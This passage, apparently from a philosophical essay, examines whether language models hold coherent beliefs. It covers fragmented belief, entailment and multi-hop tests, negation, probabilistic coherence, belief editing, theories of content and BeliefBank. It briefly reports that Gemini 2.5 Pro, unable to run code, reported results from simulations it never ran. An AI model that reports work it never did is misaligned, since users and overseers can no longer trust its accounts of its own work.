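The same problem affects Juliet. In the booth she knows how Romeo's number begins, which partly answers "What is Romeo's number?" When she read the note, she also showed that she could answer yes to "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?", which is part of that question. Under Hoek's second rule, these beliefs combine into a belief about the whole number, which she can't recall.

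Hoek can't easily drop the rules, because he derives them from his principle about belief and action. Adding impossible worlds would not help either, since in some impossible world it is 5 July but not July, and the date question would then no longer contain the month question.

A question's difficulty also depends on more than how finely it divides possible worlds. Kipper and colleagues give the example of chess, where saying whether a player can force checkmate takes only one bit of information, but describing the position takes about 133. Players can easily see the position, yet working out whether there is a forced checkmate may take far too long. Kipper and colleagues also note that Chip might recall his code from a list of options but not without one, or forget it when loud music is playing.

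### Prompts as conditions or questions

An observer can treat a language model's prompt as a choice condition and give each kind of prompt its own row in a table of credences. This fits models that, like Lucille, can pick out a fact in a multiple-choice question but can't produce it unaided. A model that reasons before answering also resembles Watson, since each sentence it writes adds new material to its prompt. But in Elga and Rayo's simple theory, Watson is assumed to remember everything he works out, while a model without some kind of memory starts its next conversation from the same table.

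A tester could fairly check local coherence by putting A, B and "A and B" in one prompt and asking for the probability of each. If the model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A, its answers are incoherent even by a standard that allows for fragmented beliefs.

Errors like GPT-5.4's in Jiang and Zhai's queues, where a single prompt contained all the facts, are harder for the theory to explain. If each prompt activates one fragment that includes everything in the prompt, that fragment already settles the order of the people. A defender could divide the prompt's information among several fragments, but would then face Bjerring and Tang's objection to extreme fragmentation.

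Hoek's account can explain the reversal effect only for a model with no view on the reversed question. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which famous bands played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" divide possible worlds differently, so a model could have an answer to only the first. But that answer settles whether Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, and this yes-or-no question is part of the second question. If the model has any view on which bands started there, even just that some were British, Hoek's second rule adds Oasis to its answer.

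The two questions about the cup and the dog divide possible worlds in the same way, so for Hoek they are one question. On his account, a model that answers yes to one and no to the other has no excuse. It can have one if its beliefs are described by an access table, because the definition of a table allows the two wordings to be different conditions.

### A mixture of views

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, propose a related picture, in which a model is a mixture of views. Each view makes every basic statement true or false, logic settles the compound statements, and each view has a probability. They define the probability that statement *f* entails statement *g* as:

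P(*f* ⊨ *g*) = 1 − Σ P(*v*), summed over every view *v* on which *f* is true and *g* is false

This is a strange measure of entailment, because it is high whenever *f* is unlikely. Suppose the views on which the cup is red have a total probability of 5%, and those on which it is red and on the left have a total probability of 4%. The formula gives "the cup is red" a 96% probability of entailing "the cup is on the right", although a red cup has an 80% probability of being on the left. Wu and colleagues use the formula only as motivation and do not estimate it directly.

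A mixture of views differs from a set of fragments if the probabilities of the views stay fixed. The credence in a statement is the total probability of the views on which it is true, and such credences always obey the laws of probability, so the model would be a single believer, coherent but uncertain. If every view treats the sentences about the cup and the dog as equivalent, a model with fixed probabilities could not answer yes to one question 90% of the time and to the other 60% of the time. That could happen only if the prompt changed the probabilities of the views, which would make the mixture very much like an access table.

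Wu and colleagues tested whether adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt changed the answers. For instance, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers to each question with such additions and 30 without, and scored how similar the two sets were.

More stable answers were more often correct. On the arithmetic problems, averaged over 16 models, a correct answer had a higher stability score than an incorrect one about 92% of the time, compared with 86% for a score based on repeating the question unchanged. On questions about high-school statistics, the figures were only 60% and 58%. A stable answer can still be wrong, but an answer that changes because of a sentence about a castle is a poor candidate for a belief. Saying that the castle sentence activated a different fragment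 would only restate that the answer changed.

### When fragments explain nothing

If each prompt gets its own fragment, it is trivial to say that a model is coherent within each fragment. Suppose a model answers a thousand yes-or-no questions about contingent matters, and the fragment for each prompt is the set of worlds in which the model's answer to that prompt is true. Every fragment fits the answer, is consistent because it contains at least one world, and is closed under entailment, as any set of worlds is. The same construction works for every possible pattern of answers, including one produced by tossing coins. If the model denies a necessary truth, the metalinguistic reply provides a fragment for that too, made up of worlds in which the sentence expresses a falsehood.

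Defenders of fragmented belief recognise the danger that their theory could fit any behaviour. Egan says that at least some pattern of behaviour should rule out interpreting someone as guided by beliefs. Elga and Rayo want choice conditions to be coarse enough to describe behaviour systematically. Hoek thinks Elga and Rayo's theory still connects belief too loosely to action. If you see someone calmly drinking tea, you can infer that they don't believe it is poisoned, but you couldn't infer this if people often failed to act on their beliefs.

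One remedy is to allow only a few fragments. Suppose a tester asks a model about ten independent facts, each in five French and five English wordings. The answers could form 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. A single consistent belief state that settles all ten facts allows only 2¹⁰ of these, or 1,024. Two fragments, one for each language, allow 2²⁰, or about a million, so the claim that the model has these two fragments still rules out nearly every pattern.

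Limiting the number of fragments is not enough if the tester can assign prompts to fragments after seeing the answers. Two fragments, one in which all ten facts hold and one in which none does, would then fit all 10³⁰ patterns, because the tester could assign every yes to the first and every no to the second. The tester has to specify in advance when each fragment applies, using something other than the answers, such as the language of the prompt or the persona the model has adopted.

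The fragments should also be stable. If French prompts activate one fragment today, they should activate the same one next week, and adding an irrelevant sentence to a prompt should not change which fragment it activates. Wu and colleagues' method could help check this.

Most importantly, fragments should predict how the model answers new questions. Suppose a French document says that a museum opened in March and an English one says May. If the model has a fragment for each language, it should say in French that the museum was already open in April, and in English that it was not. If it says in French that the museum opened in March but was still closed in April, the French fragment is not coherent, and adding another fragment for the question about April would only hide the incoherence.

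Smolin and Wilder could predict many of the most capable models' answers from a single degree of belief for each case, so fragments are worth adding only if they help predict answers that a single degree of belief misses. Evidence from inside the model might also help, since Egan mentions that some philosophers require fragments to correspond to how a system stores information. Elga and Rayo do not require this, but researchers can examine a language model's internal states far more directly than a person's.

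## Whether models accept what follows from their answers

Dividing a believer into fragments would explain why it misses some consequences of its beliefs. How often do language models actually miss them?

Testing whether a model accepts what follows from its answers takes at least three questions: whether A is true, whether B is true if A is, and, in a separate conversation, whether B is true. Only cases in which the model accepts both premises count, because a model that rejects one may have no reason to accept B. A model that accepts both premises but denies B has contradicted itself, while one that says it doesn't know whether B is true has only failed to accept something that follows from its beliefs.

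An early test used Leap-of-Thought, a 2020 dataset with triples such as "a bird has a wing", "a blackbird is a bird" and "a blackbird has a wing". In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) trained a model with about 100 million parameters to judge such claims true or false. When the model accepted the general claim, it was right about the consequence 85.6% of the time. They also checked the contrapositive. Given that blackbirds are birds, a model that denies that blackbirds have wings should also deny that birds do. When the model got a consequence wrong, it rejected the general claim only 16.5% of the time.

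These figures look very different, but both reflect the same mistakes, so the low one is not evidence of a second fault. Suppose a model judges 1,000 general claims and one consequence of each. It accepts 900 of the claims and gets 130 of their consequences wrong, and it rejects the other 100 and gets 26 of their consequences wrong. The model is right about 770 of the 900 consequences of claims it accepts, or 86%, but only 26 of its 156 wrong answers about consequences, or 17%, concern claims it rejects.

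Hase and colleagues did not ask the model whether a blackbird is a bird, so some of its mistakes may have come from not knowing this. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, asked about both premises and counted only cases in which the model accepted them. They first discarded 593 of the 1,289 triples for containing mislabelled or indeterminate claims. GPT-4 accepted the conclusion in 84.7% of the counted cases, and Claude 3 Opus in 84.0%. The best of the 14 models was Claude-instant-1.2, a smaller model, with 88.6%.

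GPT-4 also scored 87.3% on the contrapositive, but this doesn't show an improvement on the 16.5% that Hase and colleagues reported in 2021, because the two tests used different cases. Ward and colleagues included false claims, such as that a bird is a woody plant, which a model can easily reject for both birds and blackbirds. Hase and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had already made a mistake.

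All these models are long out of date, but the test would have limits with newer ones too. A model can pass without inferring anything, because it may have learned separately that blackbirds have wings. A model that said yes to everything would score 100%. A correct answer can also count as a failure. People accept that birds fly and that penguins are birds, but they rightly deny that penguins fly, because "birds fly" allows exceptions.

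### Two facts and one question

A stricter test is to ask the model for a consequence that it is unlikely to have learned as a separate fact. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a model says that Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry and that Thierry was born in 1977. To answer when Zinedine's closest friend was born, the model has to combine these two facts, which are linked by Thierry.

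Large recent models often fail such questions when they have to answer immediately. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off, using facts from the database Wikidata. Although the models had learned every fact involved, they answered only 37–64% of two-step questions correctly, and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps.

The same models did much better when the prompt supplied the facts. The prompts used invented names, so that memory could not help, and included 16 irrelevant chains of facts as distractions. The models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. At six steps, Kimi answered 29% correctly, and the other two did no better than chance. So the models can combine two facts without writing anything down, but they do so far more reliably when the facts are in the prompt than when they have to remember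 them.

Smaller models often fail to draw simple inferences even from facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that had to be inferred. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. No model did reliably better than that, including models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, although some of the largest reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. The same models almost never failed when the prompt stated the year directly.

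Changing the language adds another difficulty. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that in up to 18% of cases in its multilingual tests, models answered both single questions correctly but got the combined question wrong.

### Why the second step fails

Researchers rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on, so Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. One model correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of questions that required combining two facts. Uncertainty about the facts can't explain this gap. If a model gets each of two facts wrong 3% of the time, it still has both facts needed to answer at least 94% of the combined questions.

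Karmim and colleagues then added training text that combined facts about some of the people, in several formats. With the best mixture, accuracy on two-step questions about these people rose to 76%, even for those who were not in the later question-and-answer training. For people who were never in the combined text, it stayed at 1–2% whatever the format. Accuracy on three-step questions also stayed at that level for everyone. The models seem to have learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

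Extra text helped when it omitted the bridging person's name, perhaps because the questions omit it as well. Text that always included the name, as in "Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, who was born in 1977", did not help on its own.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why exposure matters. They trained an eight-layer network on facts about abstract symbols. On two-step questions, the network identified the bridging item by the fifth layer, so the upper layers had to find the second fact. Learning single facts had not taught them to do this, because the lower layers already find the answer to a single-fact question and the upper layers only have to convert it into output. The network therefore succeeded when the second fact had already served as a second step in training, and failed when it had appeared only as a single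 fact.

This explanation suggests fixing the problem by passing the intermediate result through the same layers again, so that the layers that look up the first fact also look up the second. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of "looped" network could answer the two-step questions that the ordinary network could not.

Looping may not be enough for a model trained the way language models are. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested networks on questions whose bridging item appeared in no two-step training example. An existing looped design answered almost none of them. Their own design passes the bridging item to the second round as if it were a word in the text, and two of its three versions answered almost every question when trained to predict only answers. But when the design was trained to predict every token, its accuracy rose and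 then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

The problem in these experiments is that models fail to use the bridging fact, not that they fail to store it. It is less clear how far this explains the behaviour of large models, which do answer many two-step questions. Ordinary text often mentions related facts close together, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this could have the same effect as their specially written examples. With real facts, it is also hard to rule out that a model learned the combined fact directly from its training data.

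### Negation and answers that commit to nothing

A test of negation asks about A and not-A separately. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, give a model some premises and ask whether they entail A, then whether they entail not-A. Let *p*(A) and *p*(not-A) be the probabilities that the model says yes to each question, leaving aside any reply other than yes or no. The violation score is:

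max(0, *p*(A) + *p*(not-A) − 1)

Consistent premises can't entail both A and not-A, so the two probabilities should not add up to more than 1. The score measures how far their sum exceeds 1.

| *p*(A) | *p*(not-A) | Sum | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

A model that almost always answers no passes as easily as one that works out the correct answer, so Mohammad and Hasan also report the sum, which they call commitment.

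They tested small open models on 204 problems from FOLIO, a collection of short logical arguments. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average violation, 0.025, but its average commitment was only 0.115, and it committed to one side in only 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B committed to one side in 79.4% and violated the rule in every problem, by 0.698 on average. We can learn little about current models from ones this small, but the results show that a consistency score can be misleading on its own, because a model can score well by rarely committing to either side.

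Two low probabilities are sometimes correct, however. In 62 of the 204 problems the premises entail neither A nor not-A, so a perfect reasoner would say no to both questions. A tester should therefore check what the premises entail before treating low commitment as a fault. Qwen2.5-3B was still at fault, because it was non-committal in more than 90% of the problems regardless of the right answer.

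The violation score would also be a poor measure of incoherence in credences about A itself. If a tester asks whether A is true, instead of whether some premises entail it, the model's credences in A and not-A should add up to exactly 1. Credences of 0.3 and 0.2 fall short of 1 by 0.5, so they are more incoherent than credences of 0.8 and 0.6, which exceed 1 by 0.4.

Larger models can also fail to commit to an answer. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 FOLIO problems in logical notation. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" without writing out their reasoning, and were told to choose "unknown" only if the premises left both true and false possible. When the premises settled the answer, GPT-5.2 still answered "unknown" 41.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet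 4.5 did so 72.6% of the time.

Huang and colleagues reduced these figures to 36.3% and 53.3% by also asking about not-A and following up when the answers were unclear or in conflict. If a model can't tell whether A follows but sees that not-A is false, the second answer implies that A follows. But with this method, Claude wrongly gave a definite answer to 21 of the problems that had none, up from 13.

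### Probabilities in one conversation and in several

Any film that scores 95% or more with reviewers also scores 90% or more, so a model with coherent credences is at least as confident in the 90% claim as in the 95% claim. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models follow this rule on questions about future events. They also tested whether models gave equivalent claims equal credences, and whether credences in a full set of alternatives added up to 1.

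Anyone who breaks these rules can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose exactly one of two teams will win, and a model has a credence of 0.6 that the first will win and 0.5 that the second will. If it treats its credences as fair prices, it will pay £0.60 for a bet on the first team and £0.50 for a bet on the second, each returning £1 if that team wins. It then spends £1.10 and gets back £1, whichever team wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

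Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B on ten scenarios for each rule. When they asked for each credence in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked for all the credences in one conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one out of 30.

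Filbry and colleagues conclude that the stronger models can apply the rules of probability but lack a single set of credences that persists across conversations. The improvement within a conversation may also be easier than it looks, because the model can see the numbers it has already given. Someone who has just given a film a 30% chance of scoring 95 or more will not give it a 25% chance of scoring 90 or more, even if they have no opinion about the film.

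Credences should also stay coherent as evidence comes in. According to Bayes' theorem, the new credence in a hypothesis is proportional to the old credence multiplied by how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence. If two hypotheses start at 0.5 each, and one makes the evidence twice as probable as the other, their credences should become 2/3 and 1/3. Given the evidence, the earlier credences therefore determine the later ones, much as premises entail a conclusion.

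Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, compared the credences models stated after seeing evidence with those a correct update would have produced. The average difference was as high as 30%. The inconsistencies appeared even in strong models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task.

Capability does seem to help in some settings. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models came closer to correct updates. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models that updated fairly well at the start of a game did worse as it went on.

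Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model keeps the same belief as the context grows. They used multiple-choice questions in which every option counts as correct, so that a model could not fail because it was unable to solve the problem. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. The models with this training also made more logical errors, however, so keeping a belief as the context grows does not guarantee logical consistency.

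### What happens when one belief changes

Changing a model's belief is a good way to test whether the model infers what follows from it. If a model has always accepted both A and B, it may have learned them separately. But if a developer makes it accept A and its belief about B also changes, the two beliefs are probably connected.

Hase and colleagues edited the weights of their 2021 model to correct false beliefs. For instance, if the model answered that a viper is not a vertebrate, they edited it to answer that it is, then asked whether a viper has a brain. The edits nearly always worked, and afterwards the model was right about the consequence in 72–76% of cases, depending on the editing method. With the best method, however, it had been right in 58% of cases before the edit, while it still got the premise wrong, so the edit accounts for only about 17 percentage points.

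Some of the remaining failures may not have been incoherent, since Hase and colleagues did not check whether the model accepted that vertebrates have brains. But the edits also changed unrelated beliefs. An edit about which award a person won should not affect what a model says about where that person studied, but in tests of this kind, more than half of the unrelated answers about the same person changed. After ten edits in a row, the model was right about only 49–61% of the consequences of the edited claims.

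Hase and colleagues also mapped which beliefs depended on which by reversing the model's answer to each of 8,642 claims and checking which other answers changed. The most influential 5% of claims each affected at least 3,087 others, and the connections looked essentially random. Reversing one answer could therefore change thousands of others, whether or not the claims were logically related.

That model is tiny by current standards, but newer work finds a related problem with facts that developers add by further training. Karmim and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models failed to combine facts they had learned from separate documents, an effect known as the two-hop curse. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces it to how the training stores the fact. If a model learns that Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, it stores "Thierry" as an answer to give, but a two-step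 question requires it to look up something else about Thierry. When the training stored facts in the form the second step needs, models combined them more often than they combined facts they already knew.

A developer who tests an added fact only by asking the model to repeat it can overestimate how well the model has absorbed it. A better test is to ask questions whose answers follow from the fact but did not appear in the training text.

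### Training models to be more coherent

Developers could also train a model on the consequences themselves. Hase and colleagues rewarded their editing method when the model accepted what followed from an edit, but this brought no improvement. Karmim and colleagues had more success, but only for people who had appeared in combined text. Since any belief has infinitely many consequences, a model that had to practise each one would never accept them all. Training is more promising if it teaches a procedure that also works on new facts, like the one the looped network seems to have learned.

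A model could accept every consequence of its beliefs and still change them at the wrong times. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* that over long interactions, some new information should change what a model believes and some should not.

### Closed and closable beliefs

Most of the failures above come from immediate answers. A model that can write out its reasoning may reach the conclusion from the same premises, with no new information. Its beliefs were not closed under entailment, but it could add the missing conclusion by reasoning. Whether it can do so depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. This resembles Soysal's distinction between having information and being able to use it within a limit on resources.

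Suppose a model has accepted both A and "if A then B". The table shows what a tester might find when asking the model about B twice, first without having it reason and then with reasoning.

| Immediate answer about B | After reasoning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Closed, at least for this consequence |
| Don't know | Yes | Not closed, but closable |
| No | Yes | Inconsistent, but closable |
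| No | No, and gives up a premise | Inconsistent at first, then repaired |
| No | No, and keeps both premises | Inconsistent even with reasoning |

A tester who asks only about B after the model has reasoned can't distinguish the last two cases. Giving up a premise is sometimes the best response, as Harman pointed out, so the tester should also ask about the premises again.

Filbry and colleagues invented eight classes of protein and told models how probable each class was at the outset and how likely each experimental result was for each class, so the correct credences after every experiment could be calculated from the prompt. Without reasoning, all five models tested soon drifted far from those credences. With reasoning, the newer models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families, came close to them however many experiments there were. These models set up the calculation correctly, and their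 remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

Models can't reach some conclusions by reasoning alone, so whether their beliefs are closable can also depend on their tools. In a harder version of the task, no exact formula gives the credences, so a model has to estimate them by running a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but it had no way to run code and reported results from simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct credences.

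Reasoning also made the newer GPT-5.4 far more consistent about Jiang and Zhai's queues, although it still often gave inconsistent answers about the longest ones. Results from models answering immediately, such as the 37–64% in *ImplicitHop*, therefore do not measure what these models can work out by reasoning. A model that answers correctly after reasoning may not have believed the conclusion beforehand.

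Reasoning can also produce an opinion that the model did not have before. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model wrote. If B follows from what a model accepts, sound reasoning should not lead to B on one attempt and not-B on another. A tester can therefore check whether a belief is closable by having the model reason from scratch several times. If it reaches B every time, it can probably derive B from its premises, but if half the attempts end in B and half in not-B, a single success may have been luck.

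## How the account of content changes which answers are incoherent

Suppose one model gives all of the hypothetical answers below, even after careful reasoning. Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain's real name, and the two sentences about Johnny have the forms P and "P, or both P and Q".

| Subject | The model says yes to | The model says no to |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and dog | The cup is to the right of the dog | The dog is to the left of the cup |
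| Twain | Mark Twain was born in Missouri | Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri |
| Arithmetic | 2 + 2 = 4 | 17 × 23 = 391 |
| Ice cream | Johnny is having ice cream | Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate |
| Eiffel Tower | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris; Paris is in France | The Eiffel Tower is in France |

The next table shows whether the sentence the model denies has the same content as one it accepts. "Bearers" are structured propositions built from the things that words stand for, and "senses" are structured propositions built from ways of thinking of those things. On the last account, every sentence has its own content.

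| Subject | Sets of worlds | Bearers | Senses | Worlds plus topic | Exact truthmakers | Bare sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and dog | same | disputed | disputed | disputed | disputed | different |
| Twain | same | same | different | disputed | same | different |
| Arithmetic | same | different | different | disputed | disputed | different |
| Ice cream | same | different | disputed | different | different | different |
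| Eiffel Tower | different | different | different | different | different | different |

If contents are sets of worlds, the model accepts and denies the same content in every case except the Eiffel Tower. The two equations are true in all worlds, and "or ice cream and chocolate" adds no worlds to those in which Johnny has ice cream. The result for Twain depends on both names referring to the same man in every world. The three sentences about the Eiffel Tower differ in content on every account, since the tower could have been in Lyon and Paris could have belonged to another country. If contents are bare sentences, no two sentences in the table have the same content.

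**Cup and dog.** If contents are built from bearers, the verdict depends on whether "to the right of" and "to the left of" stand for one relation or two. Dixon's *How to Be a Postmodal Directionalist* discusses a dilemma that Fine posed for the two-relation view. Dante's loving Bice seems to be the same fact as Bice's being loved by Dante. People who think there are two relations must either deny this or accept that a single fact can come from two different relations. If they accept it, a single state is the exact truthmaker of both sentences about the cup and the dog. The two sentences would still differ in content on an account that counts the relation as part of the content.

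If contents are built from senses, the two sentences seem to differ in content, because "right" and "left" contribute different parts. But by the Fregean test of rational acceptance they have the same content, since nobody who understands both could rationally accept one and reject the other.

**Twain.** Both sentences are about the same man, and the same birth makes both true, so they share a content on the bearer and truthmaker accounts. They differ in sense, because someone can understand both names without knowing that they name the same person. A possible-worlds account can also capture this difference by adding a second component to meaning, the rule by which a context fixes what a name refers to. "Samuel Clemens" would have referred to someone else if people's use of it had come from a different man. This approach, called two-dimensional semantics, doesn't help with the equations,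 which are true in every context.

**Arithmetic.** The equations contain different numbers, so they differ in bearers. They also differ in sense, since someone who understands both may accept the first but reject the second before calculating. Different facts about numbers plausibly make them true, in which case they also have different truthmakers, but someone who thinks mathematical truths need nothing in particular to make them true could disagree.

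Unlike "Johnny is having ice cream", the longer sentence has chocolate among its bearers and topics, and has Johnny's having both ice cream and chocolate as an exact truthmaker. Its sense also has an extra part, but nobody could rationally accept the shorter sentence and reject the longer one, so Fregeans who use the test of rational acceptance would say that the two have the same content. The model may be rejecting the longer sentence's suggestion that Johnny might be having chocolate, in which case its answers don't conflict on any account of content.

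The disputed cells for worlds plus topic depend on what topics are. If a topic is a question that divides possible worlds, "which side is the cup on?" and "which side is the dog on?" are the same topic, as are the questions about where Twain and Clemens were born. But "what is 2 + 2?" and "what is 17 × 23?" each have only one possible answer, so they divide the worlds the same way. The equations 2 + 2 = 4 and 17 × 23 = 391 then have the same content after all. Berto can avoid this result because he leaves topics undefined, but then his theory does not settle the cases of the cup and Twain.

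### Why refinement never adds a conflict

The table illustrates a general result. Let *c* be a function that assigns a content to each sentence. A model's answers conflict over one content if the model assents to a sentence *s* and dissents from a sentence *t*, and *c*(*s*) = *c*(*t*).

Another function *c*′ refines *c* if any two sentences with the same content under *c*′ also have the same content under *c*. A refinement may give different contents to sentences that have the same content under *c*.

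The result is that every conflict under *c*′ is also a conflict under *c*:

1. Suppose *s* and *t* conflict under *c*′. Then the model assents to *s*, dissents from *t*, and *c*′(*s*) = *c*′(*t*).
2. Since *c*′ refines *c*, *c*(*s*) = *c*(*t*).
3. The model's answers have not changed, so *s* and *t* also conflict under *c*.

Refinement therefore never adds a conflict of this kind, and it removes one whenever it gives *s* and *t* different contents. On the coarsest account, all sentences have the same content, so a model contradicts itself if it answers yes to one question and no to another. The finest account gives each sentence its own content, so a model contradicts itself only if it answers both yes and no to the same sentence.

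The result does not apply to every change of account, because sometimes neither account refines the other. If Fregeans use the test of rational acceptance, they separate the sentences about Twain but not those about ice cream. The bearer account does the opposite. Switching from one to the other therefore removes one conflict and adds another.

The result also applies only to the number of conflicts, not the rate. Suppose that on a coarse account a test contains 100 pairs of sentences with the same content, and a model gives conflicting answers to 20 of them. A finer account might leave only 20 pairs with the same content, with conflicting answers to 10 of them. The number of conflicts halves, but the rate rises from 20% to 50%. Researchers who report rates therefore need to say which pairs they counted.

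### What refinement leaves alone

A model can also go wrong by accepting some sentences and denying another that they entail. Write |*s*| for the set of worlds in which *s* is true. A norm against this kind of failure forbids a model to accept *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and deny *t* whenever:

|*s*₁| ∩ … ∩ |*s*ₙ| ⊆ |*t*|

The function *c* does not appear in this norm, so changing the account of content cannot change what the norm forbids. It forbids all five sets of answers. Twain's birth in Missouri entails Clemens's birth there, and Johnny's having ice cream entails the longer sentence about him. The two claims about Paris together entail that the Eiffel Tower is in France. The equation 17 × 23 = 391 is true in every world, so every claim entails it, and the model would violate the norm by denying the equation, whatever else it accepted.

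On a fine account, then, the model has not denied the very thing it accepted, but its answers still cannot all be true. A defender of fine contents who wants to excuse the model has to weaken the norm as well. (Someone could also excuse any of the answers by assigning them to separate fragments, but that would not depend on the account of content.)

One weaker norm allows a model to deny consequences of its beliefs that it doesn't recognise as consequences. Another allows it to deny consequences that introduce a new topic. The table assumes that the model recognises simple consequences, that the equations have different topics, and that swapping "right" for "left" or changing a name doesn't change the topic.

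| Subject | Norm covers everything entailed | Norm covers recognised consequences | Norm covers consequences on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and dog | at fault | at fault | at fault |
| Twain | at fault | at fault if it knows Clemens is Twain | at fault |
| Arithmetic | at fault | at fault if it has worked out the product | not at fault |
| Ice cream | at fault | at fault | not at fault |
| Eiffel Tower | at fault | at fault | at fault |

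The norm about recognised consequences fits the ordinary idea that ignorance is an excuse. A tester can also check whether the norm applies by asking the model whether Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain. If the model answers yes, its three answers about Twain cannot all be true, and ignorance of the name no longer excuses the inconsistency.

The norm about topics is harder to defend as a rule about denying claims. The tester has already raised the topic of chocolate by asking about it, and the fact that a topic is new does not justify answering "no".

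A third way to weaken the norm uses exact truthmakers. A sentence exactly entails another if everything that exactly makes the first true also exactly makes the second true. "Johnny is having ice cream" exactly entails the longer sentence, so the model would still be at fault for denying it. But a conjunction does not exactly entail its conjuncts, as Fine and Jago point out in *Logic for Exact Entailment*. The state of Midori's being tall and thin contains more than is needed to make "Midori is tall" true. A norm limited to exact entailment would therefore allow a model to accept that Midori is tall and thin and deny that she is tall, which is surely a mistake. This makes exact entailment a poor guide to which denials are coherent, though it may be useful for studying content.

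### "Not sure" in place of "no"

Suppose the model says that Johnny is having ice cream, but answers "not sure" when asked whether the sentence "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" is true. It has denied nothing, so neither the norm against denying consequences nor the definition of a conflict over one content applies. Whether its answers are incoherent depends on whether it ought to have accepted the longer sentence.

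If contents are sets of worlds, the model is unsure about something it believes, so a defender of this account would probably say that the model misunderstood the longer sentence or failed to use what it believes.

On every account that separates the two sentences, the model can believe that Johnny is having ice cream without yet believing the longer claim.

The choice of account therefore matters more here than it did when the model said no, because then at least one of its answers was false whichever account we chose. The model's answers would still be incoherent if we required full closure under entailment, but not if we used a closure rule limited to topics.

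If "not sure" expresses a credence of 0.5 and the model's credence that Johnny is having ice cream is 0.9, the answers break the rule that a claim's consequence should get at least as much credence as the claim itself. Like the norm against denying consequences, this rule depends on the worlds in which the sentences are true, so the answers are still incoherent when contents are individuated more finely.

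### Paraphrases in BeliefBank

Researchers who test models for consistency have to decide which sentences have the same content, even if they don't discuss theories of content. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) expected a system that believes eagles are birds to give the same answer to "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?", which treats paraphrases as having the same content. They also expected the system to be right about the consequences of its belief, such as that eagles lay eggs.

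Their system, however, stores beliefs as sentences. Each entry has a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight for the belief's strength. Separate constraints, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", connect the sentences. Consistency is the share of applicable constraints that the beliefs satisfy, where a constraint applies if the system believes its "if" part. Two paraphrases with opposite labels lower consistency only if a constraint connects them.

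When beliefs clash, a program searches for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty, which is the sum of the weights of every belief it changes and every constraint it leaves broken. How it individuates contents can therefore determine which belief it changes.

Suppose the system believes that a swallow is a bird, with weight 0.9, and that a swallow is a fish, with weight 0.6. Two constraints of weight 1, one in each direction, rule out its being both. (These weights are invented.) Dropping the fish belief loses a weight of 0.6 and dropping the bird belief loses 0.9, so the program drops the fish belief.

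Suppose the model believes a paraphrase, "a swallow is a kind of fish", also with weight 0.6. If no constraint mentions the paraphrase, the program still rejects "a swallow is a fish" but keeps the paraphrase. The system then scores 100% for consistency while both affirming and denying what most people would call the same thing.

If constraints of weight 1 link the two fish sentences in both directions, the program has to give up both to keep the bird sentence, for a penalty of 1.2. Giving up the bird sentence now carries a smaller penalty, because the system has counted one mistaken belief twice, once for each wording. A system with one entry for each content would give up the fish belief instead.

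| How the system treats the paraphrase | What it gives up | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| As an unconnected sentence | "a swallow is a fish" only | 0.6 |
| As a separate sentence linked by constraints | "a swallow is a bird" | 0.9 |
| As the same content, stored once | the belief that a swallow is a fish | 0.6 |

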